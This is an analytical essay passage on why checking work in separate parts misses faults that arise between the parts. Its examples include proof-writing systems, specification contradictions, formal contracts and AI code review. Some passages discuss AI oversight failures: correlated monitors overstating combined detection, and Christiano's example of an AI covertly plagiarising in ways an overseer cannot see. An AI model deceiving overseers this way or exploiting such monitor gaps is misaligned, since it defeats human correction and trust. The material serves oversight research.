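| A result is used outside its assumptions | Chapter 4 works out a safe load for traffic at 30 km/h, and chapter 8 applies it to traffic at 60 km/h | The conditions in chapter 4 |
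| A case is missing | One chapter covers a single lorry and another a queue in one direction, but none covers two lorries that meet | The cases in all the other chapters |
| Distant passages contradict each other | Chapter 3 closes a lane for repairs, and chapter 11 promises ambulance crews that both lanes will stay open | The other passage |
| The answer fits a different question | The report shows that the bridge can carry lorries today, but the council asked about the next ten years | The council's question |
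| The fault is a relation to something outside the report | An inspector copied the measurements from a report on another bridge | The other report |

More skilful checkers would not solve this. Suppose a report may use either 40 or 7.5 tonnes to define a heavy vehicle, as long as it uses the same figure throughout. Good checkers should then pass chapters 1 and 9 of a report that always uses 40, and the same chapters of a report that always uses 7.5. But a checker who sees only one chapter cannot take the other into account, so these checkers will also pass a report that combines chapter 1 of the first with chapter 9 of the second. In general, if separate checks accept two sound documents, they also accept every mixture of their parts.

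*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI safety research could go wrong in a similar way, with correct results adding up to an overconfident assessment. Suppose three studies each find, correctly, that a different monitor catches 90 per cent of attacks. Multiplying the miss rates suggests that one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the monitors all miss the same attacks, the true figure is one in ten, and a reviewer who sees only one study cannot detect the overlap. According to the paper, this problem is likely to be worse when AI systems do the research, because systems with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes.

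### Missing assumptions in published mathematics

Mathematics has well-documented examples, because a proof checker such as Lean requires people to state assumptions they would otherwise take for granted. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the journal into Lean, without the proofs. An AI audit then found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption that the theorem needs to be true.

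Most of these slips were trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive probability, with log ℓ as a factor. When ℓ is 1, log ℓ is 0, so the bound is 0 and the theorem fails. Someone who checks the argument only for larger values of ℓ will find nothing wrong with it.

*AI4SLT* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote statistical learning theory in Lean, included a formal statement that applied a rule to a curve that didn't meet the rule's assumptions. The rule puts an upper limit on the area under a curve by using a rectangle as high as the curve's higher endpoint. This works if the curve only rises or only falls, but a curve with a peak in the middle can stick out above the rectangle.

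Shifting definitions are harder to identify. Browning and colleagues found that papers in some fields rely on conventions that experts know but the papers do not state. A "solution" of a differential equation can mean a function that satisfies it in the ordinary sense or one of several weaker notions, and the definitions given do not always make clear which one is meant. If one part of an argument supplies a weak solution and the next requires an ordinary one, each part can be correct under its own definition.

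### Two levels of review in Stellar Colosseum

A system for writing long proofs has to deal with all these faults at once. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google that reviews its work at two levels. After choosing a strategy, the system divides the proof into sections and lists which earlier sections each one may use. Models then write the sections, in parallel where possible. A local reviewer checks each section against its assigned subproblem and the completed sections it depends on. When the proof is complete, a global verifier reads it as a single argument, alongside the original problem.

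If a section fails the local review, the system rewrites only that section, before later sections can build on the mistake. Lin and colleagues added the global verifier because sections that are each plausible may still not form a proof together. A later section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, definitions or notation may drift, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not match the original problem. A section may also treat a claim as established when the local reviewer accepted it only conditionally.

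The global verifier receives the local reviews and is told that a favourable one "is not itself a proof". It must read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early. Several copies review the proof independently, and if any one copy finds a concrete fatal defect, the proof is rejected, even if all the others approve. If one section misuses another, the verifier names both as possible places for the repair.

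The local reviewer's prompt also includes the original problem and the current state of the whole document, so the two reviewers differ partly in the question they have to answer and partly in when they read. Section 7 may be only a short outline while the local reviewer is checking section 3. If section 7 later applies section 3's result to a case that section 3 excluded, the local reviewer could not have caught the fault, because the text that reveals it did not exist yet.

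Lin and colleagues used the system on a problem where a solution can fail as a whole even though every local condition holds. The setting is an m × m × m grid whose edges wrap around, with three one-way links leaving each point. The task is to divide the links among three colours so that each colour forms a single closed route through all m³ points. Checking a single point means confirming that one link of each colour arrives there and one leaves. But every point also passes this check if a colour forms several separate loops instead of one.

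With six points, for example, the single route 1→2→3→4→5→6→1 passes a check of each point on its own, and so do the two loops 1→2→3→1 and 4→5→6→4. Telling them apart requires following the route or having a proof about the whole of it. The system wrote proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for two proposed solutions that cover even values of m.

Lin and colleagues do not report how many faults the global verifier caught, or how the system performs without it. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorem-proving tasks from theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3 per cent when asked directly and 54.0 per cent within the system. That gain includes the effects of multiple strategies, repeated attempts and both levels of review.

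The benchmark contains one more direct clue. Lin and colleagues ran the system once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then chose one of the two proofs to submit for each task.

| How the system chose between the two proofs | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always Gemini 3.1 Pro's | 54.0 |
| Always Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 55.0 |
| By the verdict of Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier | 64.7 |
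| By eight critiques of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proof, written by Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.0 |
| Perfect choice | 77.3 |

The internal verifier's verdicts therefore helped identify which proofs were wrong, and critiques from a different model helped more. The figures do not separate faults between sections from mistakes within a section, so the main support for the global verifier is the argument that some faults cannot appear until the sections are checked together.

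### Contradictions in a long specification

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found that reading a whole document is not always enough to find its contradictions. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, they searched for contradictions in the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document that describes how the company's models should behave.

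Two rules in different sections can contradict each other when a user asks the model to transform a text. The first is that the model should leave alone anything the user did not ask it to change. The second is that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in code with a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. Fixing the error breaks the first rule, and leaving it in breaks the second. A checker who read either section alone would have no reason to object, because each rule is sensible by itself.

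Xie and colleagues' method, VeriSpec, first splits the specification into 405 rules, each with the examples, exceptions and definitions needed to interpret it. Comparing every rule with every other would take 81,810 comparisons, nearly all between unrelated rules. The system therefore sorts the rules by topic and level of authority into 32 groups of five to 26 rules. It compares only rules with equal authority because the specification already states which level takes precedence.

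A model then searches each group five times. To report a contradiction, it must describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the surrounding context does not resolve the conflict. Two people independently examined every report. The table compares VeriSpec with five simpler methods, which all used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and had five attempts each.

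| What the model read at once | Had to justify each report in this way | Reported | Confirmed | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, as an agent | No | 9 | 0 | 27.66 |
| Whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 | 4.92 |
| Text of one section | Yes | 10 | 1 | 58.64 |
| Rules from one section | Yes | 8 | 1 | 63.94 |
| Group of related rules | No | 221 | 3 | 47.46 |
| Group of related rules (VeriSpec) | Yes | 13 | 5 | 55.62 |

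The clearest comparison is between checking the rules from one section together and checking groups of related rules. Both methods used the same rules and required the same justification, at a similar cost, but checking by section confirmed one contradiction and checking related groups confirmed five. The contradiction that the section-based methods found is between two rules in the same section. They require models to obey local law and to tell users when they omit something for legal reasons, but a law might forbid them to mention the omission.

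A model given the whole document found no contradictions that the reviewers could confirm. It often reported a tension between two passages but overlooked a nearby exception. In one case, the passage it objected to already explained how to handle the supposed conflict. Putting the right passages next to each other therefore mattered more for finding contradictions than how much the model could read.

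The comparison is somewhat unfair to the whole-document methods, which did not have to justify their reports. The single-prompt version also had only five requests, while VeriSpec made 160. Even so, the groups of related rules led to three confirmed contradictions when no justification was required, though reviewers had to reject 218 false alarms to find them. Five contradictions in one document is also a small sample, and nobody knows how many the document contains.

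VeriSpec can miss a contradiction if it puts the two conflicting rules in different groups. It also defines a contradiction as a conflict between two rules, which leaves out conflicts that arise only among three or more. For example, a model told to reply in at most ten words, repeat the user's six-word question and quote an eight-word slogan can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Forming the small groups also required other AI agents to read the whole specification, so that they could sort the rules and attach their context.

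### A correct proof of the wrong statement

To check a Lean proof, a program needs only the formal statement, the proof and the library of definitions. The question the statement is supposed to express is written elsewhere, in ordinary language.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. In the discussion archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with the problem needed to confirm the formal statement first. Thomas Bloom, who had written up the problem for the collection, explained that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two problem lists published in 1997. The harder one comes from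 a 1996 paper, and the proof appears to have no bearing on it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later lists.

In another case, the formal statement did not match the paper it came from. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) was translated into Lean by the model GPT-5.6-Sol at its author's request. Within a day, the translation exposed gaps in two of the paper's arguments that several AI reviewers had missed, and the model repaired them. About a week later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted a proof of a weaker theorem, and formal checking alone could not detect the mismatch.

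A formal statement can also omit a necessary condition. The smooth Poincaré conjecture concerns smooth spaces with the same basic shape as a sphere. Mathematicians take it for granted that such spaces are Hausdorff, meaning that any two points lie in regions that do not overlap. According to *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), a Lean version of the conjecture left out this condition, so it had a counterexample that has no bearing on the real problem. A contributor added the condition in September 2026.

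That statement belonged to *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection whose introduction warns that its statements may not capture every nuance of the originals. Browning and colleagues report that by October 2026 the collection contained 3,604 statements, and contributors had made 511 corrections to statements that did not express the intended meaning. People had written all 50 of the team's own statements by hand and reviewed them in depth, but AI auditors that read each statement alongside the original paper found mistakes in 11, which the team corrected before release.

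In the AI4SLT project, three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* therefore recommends rechecking a statement after repeated failures to prove it. This warning sign appears only when the wrong statement is false. If it is true and easier than the intended one, as with problem 124, the proof succeeds and nothing prompts a recheck.

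*AIProver* (2026) makes the comparison with the original a separate task. The model is given the theorem in English and the formal statement side by side, and has to identify which part of the formal statement expresses each clause of the English. It then checks the other direction, looking for anything in the formal statement that has no basis in the English, such as an added hypothesis. This second pass targets the kind of fault that weakened the equidistribution theorem. The two texts are often short, so the check may need little reading, but the model also has to look up definitions because a term in the library can have almost the right name and a different meaning. For problem 124, the check would also have required knowing that a different English version existed.

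It can help to hide the answer from whoever works out what the question requires. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), one model reads only the question and lists its facts, constraints and goal. Another then translates the reasoning into a form that a program can partly check. If the first model could see reasoning that breaks a constraint, it might omit that constraint to make the reasoning look valid. For example, a robot's route may consist entirely of possible moves and still cross a cell that the instructions forbid. The program tests every step against the listed constraints, so it can catch this fault only if the list includes the forbidden cell.

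### Judging work against a text the checker has not read

OpenAI met a version of this problem early on, when it trained a model to summarise whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The raters had not read the entire books, but they could give feedback quickly with help from models trained on smaller parts of the task. The summaries were sensible, and for about 5 per cent of the books they matched the quality of summaries written by people.

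Splitting the work this way can hide an important omission from every checker. Suppose chapter 2 mentions a letter that seems trivial until chapter 30 reveals that it was forged. A good summary of chapter 2 might well leave the letter out. Someone who checks that summary against the chapter has no reason to object, and someone who checks the final summary against the chapter summaries finds it accurate. Yet the plot may no longer make sense, because the letter was left out before anyone could know that it mattered.

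Christiano's informed oversight problem concerns an overseer who has to judge an AI system's work without knowing everything the system knew when it produced it. In his plagiarism example, as William Saunders retells it in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a system with access to a library has to write an original critical analysis. If it copies from an obscure book, even a highly skilled overseer can read every word of the essay and find nothing wrong. The same words would be acceptable if no such book existed, so the overseer has to compare the essay with the book to detect the plagiarism, and only the system knows which book it copied.

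In query complexity terms, a copied paragraph and the page it came from form a very short certificate of plagiarism. A certificate of originality is very long because it has to rule out every book that could be the source. An overseer who could see which books the system had opened might have to search ten books instead of a million, but this would not help if the system had memorised the passage during training.

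Saunders's proposal uses a second agent to forbid certain outputs, and sets rewards so that the system always prefers some permitted output to one it knows to be forbidden. The second agent may not need to catch copying often. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of naming the right book, a penalty about 1,000 times the gain from copying is enough to deter it, provided the system takes expected penalties into account. But if the second agent picks one book at random from a million, the penalty must be about a million times the gain. The second agent must also recognise the copying once it has the right book, which may be hard if the system has reworded everything.

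Access alone may not be enough to recognize such faults. Christiano discussed an agent that sends data across a computer interface. An overseer can see every bit and still have almost no idea whether the data will cause harm, because that depends on what the receiving system does with it.

### Knowledge that nobody thought to ask for

In all these cases, someone could in principle list what the checker was missing. A more general objection to dividing up thinking is that people often notice a problem because it reminds them of something nobody would have thought to include. A reader raised this objection to a series of essays that Harth (2020) introduced in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*. Harth had argued that a good way to divide a problem hides complexity, so each worker needs only a short account of what the others have done, much as software teams need only a description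 of each other's interfaces.

The reader's example was the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is not quite true, but programmers can rely on it because they remember the exceptions when they see a file path, user interface code, or a call to a system library. The reader compared this background knowledge to a colleague who sits silently through a meeting until someone suggests an idea that the colleague tried last week without success. In factored cognition, the colleague instead delivers a report at the start and leaves the room. Harth agreed that this was a real difficulty but thought it might be solvable.

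A checker who has not read the rest of a document can still use general knowledge, but only if something in the part being checked brings it to mind. A programmer who receives ten lines of code can recognise a risky file path without seeing the rest of the program. But if the path looks normal for Windows, and only another part of the project mentions that customers use Macs, the programmer has no reason to think of the problem, despite knowing that Windows paths can fail on Macs.

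The known exceptions could instead be made into a checklist, and each part checked against every exception. With 50 exceptions and 300 parts, this takes 15,000 small checks, which is feasible for a language model. It would catch the file path if the checklist included the question of which computers the program has to run on. VeriSpec does something similar when it gathers rules on the same topic from all over a document. But somebody has to think of the questions or topics beforehand, whereas the colleague in the meeting did not need to predict that last week's failure would become relevant.

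Debate is closer to having a colleague present throughout the work, because the opponent can object at any point. It can catch faults that appear only when the parts are seen together, as long as the opponent notices the fault and can show it to the judge, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

Stellar Colosseum addresses the meeting example more literally. It keeps a shared directory of useful results and failed approaches, including the exact point at which each attempt broke down, so later agents can check whether an idea has already failed. In one run on Erdős's unit-distance problem, the system carried partial results, objections and failures through 15 rounds of exploration and, without internet access, arrived at the central approach of a solution that OpenAI had already found. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the run without the directory, so its contribution is uncertain. The directory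 also contains only what agents selected for recording, so it may omit details that seemed irrelevant at the time but are needed later.

Even when every part has its own checker, it is worth keeping a reader of the whole work, who can notice connections that nobody planned for. Such a reader can also miss them, as the whole-document methods did on the Model Spec. In a meeting, the colleague's memory comes back without effort when someone mentions the idea, but a language model reading a long document may not recall a passage near the beginning when it reaches a conflicting one near the end.

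## Giving the checker contracts and selected context

One remedy for faults between parts is to give each checker a short statement of what they need to know about the other parts. Computer scientists have developed this idea furthest for programs, where such a statement can fully replace the withheld context.

### A function checked without its callers

A contract is a written statement of what a part may assume and what it must deliver. For a function in a program, programmers call the assumption the precondition and the promised result the postcondition. This function finds the heaviest lorry in a list of weights:

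```
heaviest(w)
  precondition:   w contains at least one weight
  postcondition:  the result is in w, and no weight in w is larger

  h = the first weight in w
  for each weight x in w:
      if x > h then h = x
  return h
```

Checking the function requires a statement that stays true throughout the loop, namely that h is in w and no weight read so far is larger than h. This is true at the start because h is the first weight, which the precondition ensures exists. Each pass keeps it true because the program sets h to any larger weight it reads. By the end the program has read every weight, so the statement is then the postcondition.

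None of this involves the code that calls the function. If 200 places in a program call it, someone checking one of those calls only has to confirm that it passes a non-empty list, and can then rely on the postcondition. If a programmer later rewrites the function to run faster but keeps the same contract, only the new version needs checking.

The notation {P} C {Q}, which grew out of Tony Hoare's work in 1969, means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. If C₁ leads from P to Q, and C₂ leads from Q to R, then running one after the other leads from P to R. Someone checking that C₂ meets its contract, {Q} C₂ {R}, needs to know Q but not how C₁ made it true, because nothing in C₁'s code could change the verdict.

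### What a part leaves alone

A checker may also need to know what a piece of code does not change. Suppose the weights stored at x and y are both 20, and one line changes the weight at x to 25. If x and y are names for the same location, the weight at y is now 25 too, but a checker can't tell from that line alone whether they are.

John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to deal with this. In this logic, P * R means that memory divides into two parts with no location in common, one satisfying P and the other R. The frame rule is then:

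if {P} C {Q}, then {P * R} C {Q * R}

Here P is "x holds 20", Q is "x holds 25", and R might describe a million other records. The checker only has to prove what happens to x, and the rule guarantees that R still holds. The rule works because {P} C {Q} in this logic requires that C use no existing memory beyond what P describes. C must also not assign to any variable that appears in R.

An ordinary document has no such boundary, because a new definition on one page can change what another page means.

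### Programs that run at the same time

Contracts are harder to write when several parts change the same thing at once. Suppose ten sensors on the bridge each run a program that adds passing lorries to a shared counter. One program reads 7 and then assumes the counter is at least 7, but whether that remains true depends on the other nine programs.

In the method that Susan Owicki and David Gries published in 1976, each program has assertions between its steps, such as "the counter is at least 7". The checker must show that no step of any other program can make one of these assertions false. For ten programs with 20 assertions and 20 steps each, this takes 10 × 9 × 20 × 20 = 36,000 comparisons. An eleventh program would add another 8,000.

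Cliff Jones proposed rely-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s. Each program has a rely condition, which lists the changes other programs may make without breaking it, and a guarantee, which lists the changes it may make itself. Here, every program's rely condition is that the others don't lower the counter, and its guarantee is that it doesn't lower it either. The checker of one program shows that the program's assertions stay true under any change the rely condition allows, and that the program's own steps respect the guarantee. For ten programs this takes 400 checks, plus 90 comparisons between one program's guarantee and another's rely condition. An eleventh program adds only 60 checks and comparisons in total.

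The declared conditions leave out detail, so a sound program can fail the check. If one sensor's program resets the counter at midnight, that program breaks its guarantee, even if no other program uses the counter then. For it to pass, the conditions would have to mention the time.

### Who writes the contract, and what if it is wrong?

Whoever writes a contract saying that no program lowers the counter must either know what all ten programs do or have the authority to impose the rule on them. As with premise selection, another worker reads the broader context instead of the checker, but many checkers can reuse the contract.

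Checking exposes some mistakes in a contract. A function fails its own check if its contract promises too much, and the check of some caller fails if the contract promises too little. But local checks can miss a contract that misstates what the whole program is for. Suppose the bridge can carry 40 tonnes in total, but the safety program's contract defines traffic as safe if no single lorry weighs more than 40 tonnes. The program will then classify two 30-tonne lorries as safe, although together they weigh 60 tonnes. Every local check still passes, because the function for finding the heaviest lorry is correct and the safety program uses it correctly.

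Language models do not yet reliably turn intentions into exact requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck in verifying AI agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Finding a good place to divide the work

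Harth proposes that a proper subproblem, unlike mere progress on a problem, has a short solution, counting only the information that matters to the whole. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour learns many things that are hard to summarise, but after working out whether to move the bishop to a particular square, they may only need to report that the move is terrible. Whoever does the rest of the work can ignore the analysis behind that verdict. Harth compares this to three software teams who, if the interfaces between their parts are simple, could write a program of 900,000 lines almost as easily as three separate programs of 300,000. Real programs seldom divide so well, though, and finding the division is part of the work.

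A short solution helps the person who uses it more than the person who checks it. The chess player can act on being told that a move is "terrible", but a checker needs the position and the replies that make the move bad. Similarly, callers can rely on a function's contract without reading the code, but somebody still has to check the code against the contract.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is less optimistic about finding such divisions. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he argues that interfaces to complex systems are rare and expensive, which is why professions such as tax accounting and contract law serve as interfaces. A buyer of petrol can specify the type, quantity, time and place, and existing standards cover the rest. An employer can't specify intellectual work as completely, and a non-expert often can't tell whether the work is good or sloppy.

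People can misjudge where even a simple system divides. Wentworth retells Don Norman's story of a fridge with separate controls labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". Each control affected both compartments, because the fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. Separate instructions for the two compartments would have matched what the owner wanted but not how the fridge worked. Someone who divides an unfamiliar problem risks the same mistake. Wentworth accepts that production lines divide work well, but argues elsewhere that a strategy of dividing up the whole problem of aligning AI could fail if just one subproblem can't be divided.

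One reply is that human organisations coordinate badly because their members have different interests and good coordinators are expensive, whereas copies of one AI system could share a goal and work cheaply. Wentworth answers from experience at start-ups of about 20 people, who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems. So some of the difficulty seems to come from conveying information.

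A stronger reply in favor of checking is that the contract doesn't have to be complete before the work begins. In another of Wentworth's examples, a designer asked an engineer to put part of a web page at the top, and they argued for about half an hour because the engineer's change pushed everything else down. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up, and the engineer's from the top down. Neither had foreseen the misunderstanding, but the designer saw immediately that the result was wrong and could now state the missing requirement that everything else had to stay in place.

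Rejected work can therefore improve a contract, provided someone who knows its purpose reviews the result. The designer knew the purpose and rejected the engineer's page, but a checker with only the original instruction would have accepted it. Checking can also work when some parts of a task have no good boundary, because a checker with the full context can review those parts while the others get a narrow check.

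### AI checkers that receive a claim and a requirement

Some AI systems from 2026 use a version of this approach. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model and a team of agents for long tasks. A checking agent receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the finished work must meet. It then tries to disprove the claim, for example by looking for a counterexample, consulting an independent kind of source, or checking names, dates and formulas.

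Apodex uses this design because a checker that reads the producer's whole history easily adopts the producer's assumptions, while one that solves the entire problem again can introduce a second chain of errors. A narrow objection also shows which claim needs repair. The evaluation compares the model with minimal supporting software to the model working as a full team. The full team also adds parallel work and extra computation, so the comparison can't show how much the narrow checks contribute.

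*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates writing the contract from doing the work. One model receives only the task and basic information about the starting state, and lists the conditions for success. It receives nothing about what the producer did, so the producer can't narrow the goal to something easier, such as passing the tests that came with the task. A second model challenges the list by describing either a bad result that would meet every condition or a good result that would fail one. Other models propose checks, run them on the finished work and review the evidence. A fixed rule then determines the verdict, which can be "unverified" if a check fails to run.

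This can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. One task was to write a fast program that finds the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix, and every answer had to satisfy an equation stated in the task. One program passed the benchmark, which tested its accuracy on a single fixed matrix of each size. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer violated the equation.

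In the main comparison, the system chose among five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. For 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system ranked a successful attempt first in 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model scored written records of the attempts. A tie for first counted as a success if any tied attempt had succeeded, which favours methods with few possible verdicts. The system could also inspect the finished work and took tens of minutes per attempt, whereas comparing two records took seconds. Sun and colleagues did not remove components one at a time or compare methods with equal computation, leaving both to future work, so the benefit of the contract itself remains unknown.

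The failures are more informative about contracts. The system got six tasks wrong. In two, it accepted failed work because the conditions treated files that the agent had altered as the standard of correctness. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. For example, it rejected a correct program that imported Python's standard sys module, because the task had named only three other modules. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. When a stronger model took over every role on selected tasks, it corrected some mistakes about where to find evidence but still made both kinds of contract error.

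### When extra context helps a code reviewer

Code review lets researchers measure the effect of giving a checker more to read. A reviewer may see only the diff (the lines a proposed change adds or removes), or also the rest of the file or other parts of the project. For *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers judged how much context each of 1,505 review comments required. Of these, 754 required only the diff, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required information from elsewhere in the project.

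More context does not reliably improve reviews by language models. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) tested eight models on 100 proposed changes and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. The score rewards finding the problems that the human reviewers found and penalises invented or repetitive comments. All eight models scored best when they saw only the diff, a summary and some basic information. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.190 with this material, 0.135 when related code was added, and 0.122 when outlines of the tests were added too. For problems that depended on surrounding code, where the extra context should have helped most, Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

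Kumar attributes the decline to models attending less to the changed lines. But the experiment is weak support for a general rule. The three prompts had about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens (word fragments), so even the fullest contained very little of a real project. It was also designed to give the diff only 40 per cent of the space, which may have left less room for the change. The paper has a single author and contains inconsistencies. It gives the shares of problems that need the diff, the surrounding file and other files as 34, 40 and 26 per cent in one place, and as 66, 21 and 12 per cent in another. It also reports that all eight models did steadily worse with each addition, but two Mistral models scored slightly higher with the fullest prompt than with the middle one.

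In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) got better results by choosing the context carefully. They had DeepSeek-V3 write a list of comments on possible problems in each of 1,438 changes to programs written in Go. A second model then revised the code in response to each comment. A list counted as successful if at least one comment led to exactly the revision the human programmers had made.

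| Context added to the diff | Average lines added | Successful lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8 |
| Random code from files changed at the same time | 149 | 23.0 |
| The surrounding function | 67 | 23.6 |
| Definitions and uses of the names in the changed lines | 81 | 23.7 |
| Similar code from files changed at the same time | 83 | 24.0 |
| The surrounding function and similar code | 149 | 25.6 |
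| All three chosen types | 216 | 24.9 |

The random code is the most useful comparison because it was as long as the best combination. It produced about a third of that combination's gain, so most of the improvement came from choosing relevant code.

In one case, a new function used an outdated version of an interface. Given only the diff, the model suggested checking that an item existed before deleting it. When it also saw a similar function from another file that used the newer version, it found the real problem. In another case, similar code helped the model notice that the argument "http" should have been "tls", but the model no longer reported this when it was also given definitions and uses.

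Combining the comments from the best setting with those the model wrote without context raised the success rate to 28.0 per cent. The problems in the two lists only partly overlapped, but the combined list was also longer, averaging 7.2 comments instead of 4.1. The success rate does not penalise wrong comments, whereas Kumar's measure does, which may help explain why DeepSeek V3 appeared to benefit from added context in the Go study but not in Kumar's. The two studies also differed in the kind of context and how the researchers selected it.

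Automatic search does not ensure a good selection of context. When Zhang and colleagues added the three pieces of code that a search model ranked as most similar, the combined score for precision and recall fell for four of five models and rose for one, by at most one percentage point in each case. Letting the models look for their own context as agents had a larger effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of comments that were correct rose from 8.7 to 39.9 per cent, but the share of known problems it found fell from about 43 to 10 per cent. The other four models got worse overall as agents.

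### Reviewing work in a fresh session

Another way to select context is to leave out the history of how the producer made the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives the corrected results from the paper's second version. F1 again combines precision and recall.

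| What the reviewer had | F1 (%) | p-value for the difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, only the finished work | 28.6 | – |
| Original session, one review | 27.1 | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 23.8 | 0.057 |
| Original session, second review | 21.7 | 0.004 |

The fresh session no longer has a clear advantage over an ordinary review in the original session. It did better than a second review in that session, but the language of the reviews also differed between those two conditions. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session came first in all three runs of the experiment, but it did so in only one.

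Song also excluded one run of the single review in the original session. In that run, 92 per cent of the reviewer's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from the model. Including the run would have made all three differences statistically significant.

The results suggest that a reviewer loses little by working without the production history, at least for errors like these. Because the errors were planted, the results don't show whether a fresh session is better at finding mistakes that follow from the producer's own assumptions. They also don't show that instructions harm a checker, who needs them to notice when a result answers the wrong question.

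### A procedure for deciding what to supply

These findings suggest choosing what context to give the checker for each claim, rather than always supplying as little or as much as possible. The council could do this for the bridge report as follows.

1. Name the form of the claim. If one page can prove it, that page is enough. If it depends on no page saying otherwise, as a permanent closure does, it requires the whole report, a trusted index or an opponent looking for an exception.

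2. List what the verdict depends on. This includes the council's question, the definition of heavy vehicles, the assumptions behind any calculation, and other passages that must agree with the claim. Somebody who knows the whole report should make the list, and somebody other than the producer should write down the requirement before seeing the answer.

3. Give the checker the items on the list, with the exact source passages and little else. If the list is too long to be useful, the claim may need a different division or a checker who reads everything.

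4. Allow the checker to answer "cannot tell" and request more. The rule that combines the verdicts should not treat this answer as acceptance. If several checkers request the same definition, it belongs in the contract for future checks.

5. Recheck a random sample with the full report, including both accepted and rejected claims. This is necessary because a checker can't request context if nothing in the excerpt suggests that it is missing. If fuller context would change 2 per cent of verdicts, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The same checker should also repeat some checks without any new context, because language models sometimes change their verdicts by chance. If the full report changes verdicts more often than repetition does, the council should look at which passages made the difference and supply them for similar claims.
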